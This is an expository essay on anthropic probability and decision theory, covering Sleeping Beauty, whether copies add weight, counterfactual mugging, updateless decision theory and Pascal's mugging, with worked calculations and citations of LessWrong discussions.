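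For most purposes this makes no difference. Once both know they are in World 1, its weight multiplies every benefit there by the same amount, so it can't affect how they rank acts whose effects stay in that world. They still disagree about acts that affect both worlds, and about what to do when they can't tell which world they are in. Their weights can also be wrong by their own standards. For example, Ann might base her weights on simplicity but misjudge which world has the shorter description.

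Kokotajlo imagines physicists who are divided over which measure of simplicity to use, with the two camps expecting different results from a huge new particle collider. On the caring view, their dispute is an ethical one and the experiment can't settle it. The camp that turns out to be "wrong" can say that it never made a prediction and has just found itself in a world it had cared less about. Both camps would use the same physics after the result, so the practical damage might be small. But science would still lose a lot, because nobody could say that one camp had reasoned better than the other.

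Ann and Ben may be able to help each other by each conceding in the world that matters less to them, but their weights don't determine the terms of such a deal. Ann's weights also don't give anyone else a reason to accept her discount. If she tells a woman in World 2, "Your welfare counts for a ninth as much as a neighbor's in World 1," the woman can reply that this is a fact about Ann. If a believer in realityfluid said the same thing, it would be a claim about the woman herself, and she would have to consider whether it was true.

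## Whether extra copies add weight

Suppose a person's mind runs as a program on a computer, and a second computer starts running the same program on the same inputs, so that the two runs never differ. Should the person's preferences now count twice? Someone who believes in realityfluid has to decide whether the second run has any of its own, and someone who thinks weights are preferences has to decide how much she cares about that run. Much of the debate starts from a puzzle about one person who may wake up twice.

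### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If it lands heads, they never wake her again. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, then wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

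The two standard rules for such questions give different answers. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, defines them roughly as follows:

- **Self-sampling assumption (SSA).** Keep the ordinary probability of each world, then treat yourself as a random pick from the observers in that world who belong to your reference class, the set of observers you might have been. Heads stays at 1/2, and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each.
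- **Self-indication assumption (SIA).** Treat yourself as a random pick from all the observers you might be, in any possible world. The three possible wakings are equally likely, so heads gets 1/3.

Each rule has an awkward consequence. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, SSA raises her confidence in heads to 2/3, although the researchers don't need the coin until Monday night and might not have tossed it yet. SIA gives a sensible 1/2 at that point, but it lowers her confidence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 just because she woke up, which she knew would happen. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle which rule is right, because in 100 runs with 50 heads, someone who always guesses tails is right at 100 of the 150 wakings but in only 50 of the 100 runs.

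Betting for money seems to favor 1/3. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi has Beauty bet at every waking, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. She loses twice after tails, so the policy breaks even:

1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × (1 + 1) = 0

A bet on heads that wins 2 or loses 1 normally breaks even when the chance of heads is 1/3. Sleeping Beauty breaks even on it with a fair coin because she places the bet twice if the coin lands tails. Someone who stayed awake throughout would want the same odds from a bookmaker who doubled the bet after tails, so the odds don't show that two wakings have twice the weight of one.

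### A forgotten piece of chocolate

Winnings add up after the experiment, but it's less clear that forgotten experiences do. Matolcsi therefore replaces the money with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty chooses between two options. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads. The other gives her a piece if a random number, drawn afresh each time, is below p. Her "probability" of heads is the p that leaves her indifferent between them.

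If eating two forgotten pieces is exactly twice as good as eating one, the first option is worth 1/2 and the second is worth 1/2 × p + 1/2 × 2p. The two options are equal when p is 1/3.

Now suppose that having the same experience twice is no better than having it once. Then all that matters is whether she has it at all. After tails, she misses out only if both draws fail, which has a chance of (1 − p)². She is indifferent when

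1/2 = 1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

Doubling both sides and expanding gives 1 = 3p − p², or

p² − 3p + 1 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Matolcsi himself thinks a second piece adds something, but less than the first. If it adds half as much, p is 3 − √7, or about 0.354.

These numbers also depend on how the generator works. If it drew one number for both wakings, someone who gave repeats no value would be indifferent at p = 1/2, which is the SSA answer. It seems odd for the probability of heads to depend on this, and Matolcsi concludes that in such cases one should ask about the exact bet and not about probabilities. When he changes the prize to a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, he thinks the answer is 1/3 again, presumably because two planets are plainly better than one.

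A commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* objects that a human being can't have exactly the same experience twice, because the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics forbids it. If so, Beauty's two pieces of chocolate would clearly count double. The theorem rules out a machine that can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. It doesn't quite rule out two identical experiences, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying a digital program. But the commenter is surely right that a real sleeper's two wakings would differ in some small way, so minds on computers are a better test of whether exact copies add weight.

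### Whose winnings count

Armstrong does without self-locating probabilities altogether. His anthropic decision theory uses the coin's ordinary probability, the fact that identical copies make the same choice, and what those copies care about. At each waking, Beauty can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she is a total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of all her copies, buying is worth

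1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she buys at any price below £2/3. If she is an average utilitarian, who goes by the copies' average welfare, buying is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x

and she stops at £1/2. The total utilitarian bets as if she had used SIA, and the average utilitarian as if she had used SSA. They agree about every fact in the case.

The argument assumes that Beauty can commit herself on Sunday to the policy she thinks best at that point. In some cases nobody exists beforehand to make such a commitment, as when a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails. To cover these cases, Armstrong adds the principle that a problem's history doesn't matter if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same.

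Selfish people are harder to classify. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, chosen at random, and if it lands tails, it creates both. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own body. A psychologically selfish Beauty also cares about Snow White if Snow White is the only one who exists, because Snow White then has exactly the mind Beauty would have had.

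| Result | Chance | Value to a physically selfish Beauty | Value to a psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price she pays | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The theory also explains why SSA is so sensitive to the choice of reference class. Suppose an average utilitarian cares about other people besides the copies. The most she will pay rises from £0.50 to about £0.57 if there is one such person, to about £0.65 if there are ten, and towards £2/3 as the number grows. Widening the reference class moves SSA's probabilities towards SIA's in much the same way.

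An agent may bet like a follower of SIA even if she doesn't care about her copies at all. Armstrong describes an agent devoted to a single cause, such as making paperclips, and indifferent to anyone's welfare. She pays up to £2/3 because two copies earn twice as much for the cause. Her bets therefore don't show that she gives her copies any weight.

Bets also don't reveal which probabilities someone accepts. Suppose a ticket pays £1 on tails. A person who gives tails 1/2 and counts both copies' purchases would pay up to £2/3 for it, the same as a person who gives tails 2/3 and counts only her own purchase. Someone who gives tails 2/3 and counts both purchases would pay up to £4/5, which counts the second copy twice.

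Armstrong applies the theory to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". In this thought experiment, it is unknown whether the universe has a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher uses SIA to bet on the larger number at a trillion trillion to one, even when strong experimental evidence favors the smaller. On Armstrong's approach, if the number of philosophers making this bet grows with the universe, those who add up everyone's winnings can accept such odds because so many more of them would win in the larger universe. Those who average the winnings would want even odds. Neither group has to claim to know the size of the universe, but the approach also gives no answer to someone who is merely curious about it.

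### One experience or two

Whether to add or average is partly a question about values, but it may also depend on whether a second identical brain has an experience of its own. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) uses "Duplication" for the view that it does and "Unification" for the view that there is only one experience. He thinks Duplication is true, and his first argument is moral. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to object to it. Torturing someone would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else.

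His second argument is that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists already. If Unification is true, nobody could then cause any new pain or pleasure. Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. Even where somebody makes every possible observation, a reading can count as evidence if far more observers get it when it is true than when it is false. But if identical experiences count only once, each precise experience of a true or a false reading occurs exactly once, so we can't use frequencies as evidence.

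These seem like good arguments against merely listing the different experiences that occur. They are weaker as arguments for counting copies, because in an infinite universe the count is already infinite, and one more pain doesn't change it. Under Duplication, a torturer can cause a new experience, but we still need some kind of measure or frequency to say he has made the universe worse.

Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires. Someone slides a thin insulating sheet lengthwise through every part of it and later pulls the halves apart. He argues that the second experience appears when the insulation goes in, because each half would then respond to its own inputs independently. Until then, current would flow around a blockage in one half by crossing into the other. If the insulation is imperfect and lets signals through at random,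 the system is somewhere between one computer and two. Bostrom concludes that some cases of partial duplication involve a fractional number of identical experiences.

Others take such cases as a reason not to count copies at all. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a conscious program that runs on falling dominoes. If somebody cuts every domino in half, are there now two minds? If somebody works through the program by hand, does a thicker pencil produce more experience? On the view the essay calls Ignore-Copies, the number of physical copies can't matter because it isn't well defined. Bostrom's fractions offer one answer to the domino puzzle, but he must then accept that a mind can exist one and a half times over.

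### Copying a lottery winner

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky shows what could go wrong if copies do add weight. A person who exists as a computer program buys a ticket in a quantum lottery, with odds of a billion to one, and then does the following:

1. She suspends herself before the draw.
2. If her ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of her and runs them for ten seconds, long enough for them to see that they have won.
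3. The computer then merges the copies, which are still identical, back into one and lets her carry on.
4. If her ticket loses, she simply wakes up.

While the copies are running, the winning branch has a weight of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000, against about 1 for losing, so she should be 99.9% sure of seeing a win when she wakes. Merging the copies doesn't change anyone's ticket, so it seems she should expect to stay a winner. She has apparently used computing power to put herself in the winning branch, although everyone else still sees her lose a billion times for each win.

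Yudkowsky lists five responses and is reluctant to accept any. One is to accept that the trick works. Another, which Bostrom suggested to him, is to say that she should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This breaks the ordinary rules of probability, since every winner at five seconds is still a winner at fifteen. A third is to deny that there is any fact about whose experiences she will have next. A fourth is to deny that copies add weight, but then she might run a trillion slightly different versions of herself, make them forget the differences, and merge them.

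The last response is to look for a rule like the one quantum branches follow. If a branch with a weight of 10⁻⁹ splits into a trillion equal parts, each part has a weight of 10⁻²¹. The total stays at 10⁻⁹ before and after the parts merge, so the trick fails with quantum copies. Yudkowsky couldn't see how to get a similar rule for computers, because people can add processors or switch them off.

Dai replied that the feeling of anticipation evolved in creatures that couldn't copy themselves, and would mislead them once they could. Updateless decision theory doesn't use anticipation, but people's preferences depend on it. Suppose someone will torture you in an hour, and you can first make nine copies who will escape. Your chance of "ending up" tortured seems to fall from 1 to 1/10, but the same amount of torture takes place. Dai thought one had to settle whether this was an improvement before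 switching to the updateless theory. Twelve years later, he said he had mostly given up on the problem.

Stating what the agent values removes at least some of the mystery. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* replaces anticipation with trades in chocolate bars, made by an agent who cares about the average outcome across her future copies. She wouldn't give up a bar now so that one winning copy could have two, because she would value that return at only 2 divided by a million trillion bars. With Yudkowsky's odds, even two bars for every winning copy would be worth only two billionths of a bar to her. An agent who adds up the outcomes instead would value the same offer at 2,000 bars because so many copies would receive chocolate, although her chance of winning would be no higher.

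### The argument from quantum amplitude

Quantum mechanics may also give a reason to count identical copies. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* argues that anyone who ignores copies has trouble accepting the leading explanations of the Born rule. Carroll and Sebens's explanation, for example, relies on an observer's uncertainty about which branch she is in. On the Ignore-Copies view, identical observers can't sensibly ask which one they are, so they can't have the uncertainty the explanation requires.

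The essay's case against Deutsch's explanation uses twelve ordinary computers that all run the same conscious program. Event A gives eight of them a reward, and event B gives it to six. Someone who ignores copies thinks A and B are equally good, since each produces one kind of happy experience and one kind without the reward. But Deutsch's reasoning about branches seems to apply here as well:

1. If six computers get x and six get z, symmetry makes the result worth (x + z)/2.
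2. Similar reasoning makes a division into three groups of four worth the average of their three rewards.
3. If eight get x and four get z, follow this with a second game in which four of the eight gain y and the other four lose y. The second game is worth nothing to anybody beforehand, so it doesn't change the total value.
4. There are now three groups of four, worth ((x + y) + (x − y) + z)/3 = 2x/3 + z/3.

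If z is 0, event A is worth 2x/3 and event B is worth x/2, so the program should prefer A. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must also reject a step that Deutsch uses for quantum branches.

As the essay notes, this is a tension rather than a contradiction. Someone could follow Greaves and treat care in proportion to squared amplitude as a basic principle. She could then give each experience the total squared amplitude of the branches where it occurs at least once, however many computers run it in each. The same calculation gave Beauty 0.382. But she would need to explain why a repeat in another branch adds weight when a repeat on another computer in the same branch doesn't.

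She can't also ignore repeats across branches. A commenter on the essay points out that if people fill a computer with quantum random bits and run it, every program that fits will run in some branch. Every experience that a computer of that size can produce then already exists, so if weights don't matter, nothing anyone does matters. The essayist accepted this and hoped that many worlds and the Ignore-Copies view were not both true.

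*The quantum amplitude argument against ethics deduplication* concludes that running a being's experience twice counts as more experience. A commenter objects that physics assigns weights to branches but doesn't connect them to consciousness. Our own branch must have a weight below 1, yet our experiences don't feel faint. The commenter also mentions Deutsch's proposal that each branch is a set of identical worlds and that its weight reflects how many there are. If so, amplitude reflects the number of copies, and the argument succeeds. Otherwise, the argument depends on an analogy between amplitude and processors, which may not hold. A commenter on *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* notes that doubling the size of a computer's transistors seems to add nothing to the life of the person running on it, while doubling the amplitude would multiply its weight by four. Adding a second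 processor might be more like using larger transistors than like increasing the amplitude.

### Could an agent gain by copying itself?

Whether copying adds measure depends on what measure is. Under UDASSA, it depends on how many bits it takes to locate each copy. If a computer has a 300-bit pointer and someone builds a second one with an equally long pointer, the program's weight doubles from 2^(−300) to 2^(−299). But if the shortest pointer uses 300 bits to reach a room containing a trillion copies, picking out each copy takes about 40 more bits. The trillion weights of 2^(−340) then add up to roughly 2^(−300), so copying has only divided the original weight. A computer two atoms thick may already have two equally good pointers, one to each layer. Separating the layers would then add no measure, whereas for Bostrom it creates a second experience.

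Yudkowsky's rule of dividing a universe's reality fluid equally among its causal elements gives extra copies weight. Running the program on a second computer uses matter that was previously doing something else, so the program's share grows and the share of its surroundings shrinks, while the universe's total stays the same.

A branch's squared amplitude doesn't change when someone starts another computer in that branch. If the branch has a weight of 0.2, one can give two copies 0.2 each or split the weight into 0.1 each, and quantum mechanics doesn't determine which to use. On the caring view, nobody has to count the way the copier prefers, so her extra copies add weight only for people who already care about each copy separately.

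Suppose Ann and Ben live as programs in a town that can build either a museum, which Ann would enjoy, or a park, which Ben would enjoy. Ann makes 99 copies of herself. If the town adds up everyone's enjoyment and accepts Duplication, the museum wins by 100 to 1. This may be the right result, since a hundred people would now enjoy the museum. But suppose Ann only wants an old church to survive, whether or not she ever sees it. Ann and her copies all want the same thing, and it is hard to see why saving the church would now be a hundred times more valuable.

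Copying can still increase what she can do, because a hundred copies who decide alike can do a hundred times as much work for the church if she can pay for the computers. In his reply to *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Dai suggested that a sensible notion of evolutionary success would depend on how much of reality an agent controls, not on how many copies it has.

The town could protect itself by giving each of Ann's hundred copies a hundredth of her original vote, just as splitting divides a quantum branch's weight. But it should count each copy's suffering in full, because otherwise torturing all hundred would be no worse than torturing Ann alone.

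## Whether worlds known to be unreal still count

Ann's copies exist, but it is harder to say whether an agent should give any weight to an outcome she knows did not happen. Vladimir Nesov (2009) devised the standard test case in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You had never heard of this game, you will never meet Omega again, and paying now brings you nothing.

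Before the toss, being the sort of person who pays was worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and being the sort who refuses was worth $0. After tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0.

Nesov points out that anyone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused Omega. She would then pay, because refusing would cost her more. But you learned of the game too late to sign one. To rule out an easy answer based on quantum branching, Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in the overwhelming measure of branches, so practically nobody in the quantum state gets the $10,000.

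Most people's first reaction is to keep the money. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page notes that the usual decision theories, causal decision theory (which judges an act by its effects) and evidential decision theory (which judges it by what it is evidence for), also recommend refusing Omega. Yet both would have recommended agreeing if the agent had been asked beforehand.

### Keeping the original weights

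Updateless decision theory removes this conflict by having the agent go on using the weights she had before she learned anything. She chooses a policy π, which assigns an action to every observation she might make, and scores it by

V(π) = Σ m(w) × U(π, w)

This is the usual sum of measure times utility, except that m(w) is her original weight on each world and the sum scores a whole policy instead of a single act. She picks the policy with the highest score and does what it prescribes for the observation she has made. An agent who updates would first set the weight of every world she has ruled out to zero and scale up the rest. The updateless agent skips that step, so the heads world keeps its weight of 0.5 even after she has seen tails.

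Dai first proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where he writes the game as a short computer program in which the player starts with $100. A player who would pay Omega ends up with nothing if it asks her for money and with $10,100 if it doesn't. A player who would refuse has $100 either way.

- Paying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050
- Refusing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

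The difference is again $4,950.

Dai's own formula is more general, because a real agent can't work out everything that follows from her choice. He treats each world as a program, and the agent as a procedure that some of those programs run. On receiving an input X, she chooses the output Y that maximizes

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where E is a list of how all the programs she cares about might run, and P_Y(E) is how probable she thinks that list is if her output for X is Y. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates this version and a later one that Dai called UDT1.1. The later version chooses the whole policy at once. This matters if, for instance, a prize depends on giving different answers to two inputs, since choosing each answer separately gives the agent no way to coordinate them.

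An agent who never updates can still respond to evidence, as with Matolcsi's sword and dragons. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent has to state the probability that the ball will be red, and she scores better the more probability she gives to the actual color. Her best policy is to say 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, just as an agent who updates would.

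The two kinds of agent also agree whenever an agent's choice has no effect on the worlds she has ruled out, because those worlds then add the same amount to every policy's score. They matter to her decision only if something in them depends on what she would do here, as Omega's prediction does.

When something does depend on it, her counterfactual self's interests can easily outweigh her own. With equal weights, a dollar after heads counts as much as a dollar after tails, so she should hand over $9,999 of real money for $10,000 that nobody will receive. Commenters on Nesov's post raised the stakes. In one version, Omega would have told you how to build a safe superintelligence if the coin had landed heads, and now asks you to murder 15 people. One commenter said he would do it. Another objected that at such stakes you are more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. This is a good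 reason for caution in practice, but a third commenter avoided the objection by imagining a world where everyone knows that Omega exists and keeps its promises.

### Caring only about the actual world

Someone who refuses to pay can reject the original weights altogether. She cares about real people, and giving Omega $100 makes a real person poorer without benefiting any other real person. She gave heads a weight of 0.5 only because she didn't know how the coin would land. Now that she knows, she sees no reason to keep acting on that weight.

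An altruist could hold this view too. She could refuse to pay so that she can give the $100 to a hungry family, and see no contradiction in ignoring a family that exists only in the heads outcome. She can also admit that payers do better on average, and that she would have bound herself to pay if she had heard of the game before the toss. At that point either outcome might have been real, so binding herself would have been a sensible way to help whoever turned out to exist. But she didn't bind herself, and wishing she had been a different sort of person isn't a reason to lose $100 now.

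Dai debated this position with a critic in the comments on Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Matolcsi wanted to commit his future self to a bargain that involved a large sacrifice and might no longer appeal to him once he was safe. Dai asked why his future self would comply, since an adult who had vowed as a child to spend any future fortune entirely on comic books and action figures would just ignore the vow. Matolcsi agreed that he couldn't truly bind himself, but thought that a rich adult would usually keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures.

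A reader was surprised to hear this from Dai, since updateless decision theory seems to require that kind of loyalty to an earlier self. Dai replied, "I actually no longer fully endorse UDT." He still preferred it to any other specific approach he knew of, but he thought it had many open problems and might be replaced by something better. He added that if his future self followed the theory, it would be because that self thought it was right, not because Dai had committed him to it. He was even more opposed to building it into AIs, which might then never give it up.

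The critic then said that he intrinsically cares only about the real world. As far as he could tell, the standard reason for acting as if nonexistent worlds matter is a rule that one's choices should be consistent over time, and he saw no independent reason to accept that rule. He therefore thought it would be a mistake to pretend to have other preferences. The critic seems to be Anthony DiGiovanni, who rejects the same kind of argument in his collection of short LessWrong posts, *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*.

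Dai found this combination of views puzzling. If only one world is real and you care only about that one, your later self has the same goal as you do now and knows more about which world it is, so it is odd for a decision theory to have you restrict your later self's choices. Dai thought wanting to do so would make more sense for someone who believes that all mathematical worlds are real but cares only about those she might still be in, which become fewer as she learns more. Her earlier and later selves would then have different values. But he thought this would be a strange way to be altruistic.

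DiGiovanni answered with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him from a cash machine when you get there. In the desert, you want him to predict that you will pay, but by the time you reach the machine you are already safe, and paying only costs you money. DiGiovanni argued that the later self has different incentives because of what it has learned, and he didn't think this meant it had different values.

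This seems to answer Dai's puzzle. The earlier self can want to influence a prediction that no longer benefits the later self, without distrusting the later self's judgment. But an agent like this is unstable in one respect, because if she could rewrite her own motives, she would turn herself into someone who pays. LessWrong's page raises this as a concern about AI systems, which might be able to rewrite theirs. An agent with this ability would still have no reason to become fully updateless. If she rewrote herself on Tuesday, she would arrange to pay for coins that Omega tosses from Wednesday onwards, but would still refuse to pay for a coin that she already knew had landed tails on Monday.

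### Does consistency over time need a reason?

DiGiovanni's posts discuss a related argument by the philosopher Adam Elga. Imagine a woman who cares only about money and whose probability for rain is a wide range rather than a precise number. Someone offers her two bets in turn. Say the first wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees her $5. But because her range is so wide, she may reasonably refuse each bet and end up with nothing. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person wouldn't have such imprecise probabilities.

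DiGiovanni thinks the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the agent should commit in advance to avoiding the sure loss. If she refuses the first bet, she can commit to accepting the second without changing what she believes. By the same reasoning, a person who hears about Omega's game before the toss should commit in advance, but it is too late for someone who first hears about it afterwards to do so.

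*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a compromise. It explains the updateless recommendations as cooperation with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory. This makes paying Omega easier to understand, since people often keep promises after they stop benefiting from them. But Nesov's player never promised anything, so a player who refuses to pay can reasonably ask what she owes a past self who had never thought about the game.

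A symmetrical version of the game is a stronger challenge to the refuser. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the player would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900, and someone who never pays gets nothing. Refusing now leaves her worse off in the real world whichever way the coin lands.

She has a reply to this too. If she knows she reasons the same way after heads and after tails, then paying now means she would also have paid after the other result. She can therefore pay to receive a real $10,000, without caring about anyone unreal. Omega could block this reply by asking for $100 after heads and $200 after tails, so that she might pay one, refuse the other, and again go home with nothing. This seems to be the best argument for keeping the original weights. But it shows that the disposition to pay is profitable, which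 she had already admitted, not that people in the unreal outcome matter.

Some people think that even someone who cares only about real events has a reason to pay in Nesov's original game. Omega may make its prediction by running a simulation of you, and you might be that simulation. If so, your decision to pay causes the real you to receive $10,000. A participant in *Why is it a 50⁄50 chance?*, a LessWrong discussion of this idea, objects with a game in which Omega asks for $101 and gives only $100 in return. Before the toss, paying is worth

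0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50

Now suppose Omega makes its prediction by running two simulations. If you think you are equally likely to be either of them or the real player, the chance that you are a simulation is 2/3, and paying seems to be worth

2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

You would then join a game that loses money on average, because you counted a single $100 prize once for each simulation. Sleeping Beauty's repeated bets carry the same risk. The idea also fails if Omega can predict you without creating anyone who has experiences, and Nesov's story doesn't rule that out.

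A more serious difficulty for the refuser is that she has to be sure the other outcome is unreal. Nesov's stipulation excludes quantum branches, but if every mathematical structure exists, there is a world somewhere in which the coin landed heads. Dai's 2009 post recommends treating Tegmark's Level IV as the default for decision theory, partly because nobody can rule it out. Let r be the probability that the heads world is real and has the same measure as ours. An altruist who cares equally about everyone real should then pay if

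r × $10,000 − $100 > 0

that is, if r is more than 1%. DiGiovanni finds the arguments for Level IV unconvincing, but there is a big difference between doubting a theory and giving it less than a 1% chance. He could still refuse if he cares only about the world he is in, whatever else exists. That is a narrower position than caring only about what is real, and it is closer to the kind of altruism that Dai finds strange.

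### Weights on impossible worlds

In another version of the game, Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, so even a multiverse would contain no world where the result is different. If the digit is odd, Omega asks you for $100. If it is even, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would have paid if the digit were odd. You haven't calculated the digit, so you give each possibility a weight of 1/2, and the policy of paying is again worth $4,950. You then calculate the digit and find that it is odd.

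The digit of π could never have been even, whereas a coin that landed tails could have landed heads. Level IV contains every mathematical structure, but that digit is the same in all of them. If a world's weight is how real it is, the world with the even digit has always had zero weight. An agent who still pays must therefore be treating her weights as something other than degrees of reality.

This is a reason to define the weights by care instead of existence. On one definition, you care about a hypothetical if you would pay a penny today, unconditionally, to stop your loved ones from dying in it. Before you have calculated the digit, you would pay a penny to protect them if it is even and another to protect them if it is odd, although you know that one of these cases is provably impossible. So your choices already depend on caring about something that doesn't exist, and a decision theory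 for people with limited time to calculate needs to keep that information.

The argument works well for the period before the calculation. Somebody who gave every impossible case a weight of zero from the start couldn't insure against a mathematical mistake, or take a fair bet on a digit she hadn't worked out. But ordinary uncertainty also explains why you would pay both pennies, since you don't know which case is impossible. After calculating the digit, most people would stop paying to protect anyone from its being even. The penny test therefore doesn't show that the impossible case should keep its weight after the calculation, as paying Omega requires.

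DiGiovanni calls this kind of updatelessness "pretty bizarre". He suspects that its appeal comes from thinking of oneself as an algorithm that runs in many possible worlds rather than as a physical object in one of them. An algorithm's output would be the same wherever it ran, so it might make sense for it to follow a policy that ignores whether a digit of π is odd. But DiGiovanni thinks algorithms are abstractions people use to describe physical processes. One reply defends the algorithmic picture because it at least gives the consequences of a choice a clear meaning. For an agent that knows its own program, the consequences of doing X are whatever follows logically from the statement that the program outputs X. The reply concedes that people don't know their own programs, so it's unclear how to apply this to them.

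Even an agent willing to give weight to impossible worlds has to work out what happens in them, and logic doesn't settle this. In a world where 1 + 1 = 3, for example, 2 = 3, since 2 is 1 + 1. But each 1 is also 1 + 1 − 1, which is now 3 − 1, or 2 by ordinary subtraction, so 1 + 1 = 2 + 2 = 4. The answer depends on the order of the inferences. A world with a different digit of π has the same problem, although the contradiction may take longer to find. Omega's offer makes sense only if the agent can imagine the digit changing while the $10,000 and the rest of arithmetic stay the same.

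### How far back to go

With a coin, it seems obvious which weights to keep. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* traces the two 0.5s in Nesov's calculation to the probability each result had before Omega said how the coin had landed. A digit of π has no such starting point, because the agent could have calculated it years ago and an ideal mathematician would never have been unsure of it. If the agent sets aside all her mathematics, she can't even work out that the policy is worth $4,950. So she has to pretend not to know the digit while still using the rest of what she knows, and nobody has a general rule for which knowledge to set aside.

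Ordinary facts cause similar trouble. If q is her original weight on the outcome that would have brought her the money, she should pay when

q × $10,000 > (1 − q) × $100

which means when q is more than about 0.99%. Suppose Omega's offer depends on whether a certain volcano erupted in 1600. As a child she would have given this a probability of 50%, and after a degree in geology she gives it 0.1%. Omega now tells her that the volcano didn't erupt, and asks for $100. By her childhood weights, paying is worth $4,950. By the weights she had just before Omega spoke, it is worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100, or about −$90. The theory tells her to use her original weights, and that seems to mean ignoring the geology degree. It also seems to mean going back past childhood, to the weights she would have had before making any observations at all. Dai's complaint about those was that no definite set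 of weights expresses total ignorance.

The weights on different kinds of predictor matter as well. A commenter on Nesov's post invents No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega is p and the chance of meeting Omega is 1 − p, paying is the better policy only if

(1 − p) × $4,950 > p × $10,000

or when p is below about 33%. One natural response is that Omega has in fact appeared and No-mega hasn't. But relying on this would be updating, as another participant pointed out. The defender has to say that No-mega was always much less likely than Omega, or that some further being who rewards payers cancels it out. Neither claim is absurd, but nothing in the theory supports them.

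Dai now finds the whole state of decision theory very confusing. In an exchange collected in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Martín Soto says he doesn't find updatelessness confusing in the same way. He thinks it comes down to choosing one's priors, which takes a kind of moral deliberation that isn't special to decision theory. If he is right, there is no correct answer to how much of her education the geologist should set aside. She has to decide how much she cares about a world in which the volcano erupted, and another geologist with the same evidence could reasonably decide differently and keep her $100.

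## Penalties on claims to affect vast numbers of people

Omega is honest by stipulation, but a stranger whom nobody has reason to trust can also cause trouble for an agent that adds up measure times utility. He only has to mention a large enough number of people. Yudkowsky introduced this problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a man asks for $5 and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it.

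In this notation, 3^3 is 27 and 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Yet a short program can compute 3^^^^3, so an agent who weights worlds by simplicity can't dismiss the story just because the number is large.

*Pascal's Muggle* uses two smaller numbers to show when a story's complexity no longer makes it improbable enough to offset the lives at stake. If the man offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), his story is improbable enough to offset that number if it takes more than 332 bits to specify, because 2³³² is about 10¹⁰⁰. A world with a Matrix Lord in it may well be that complicated. But if he offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol), the story would have to take more than a googol bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

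Several readers of the 2007 post replied that the man might just as easily kill the people because he got the money, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky answered that an agent who calculates the two probabilities has no reason to find them exactly equal. Any difference between them, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

The problem arises even without a mugger. LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* page reports a proof by Peter de Blanc that if an agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, and her utilities for what she might observe have no upper limit, her expected utilities are undefined.

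### One chance in N

The economist Robin Hanson responded to the problem in the comments on the 2007 post by proposing that outcomes in which many people get hurt should have little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to do. Yudkowsky thought this made sense because 3^^^^3 people can't all have sole control over each other's existence. The more people whose existence one person would control, the less likely you are to be that person. He later called this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

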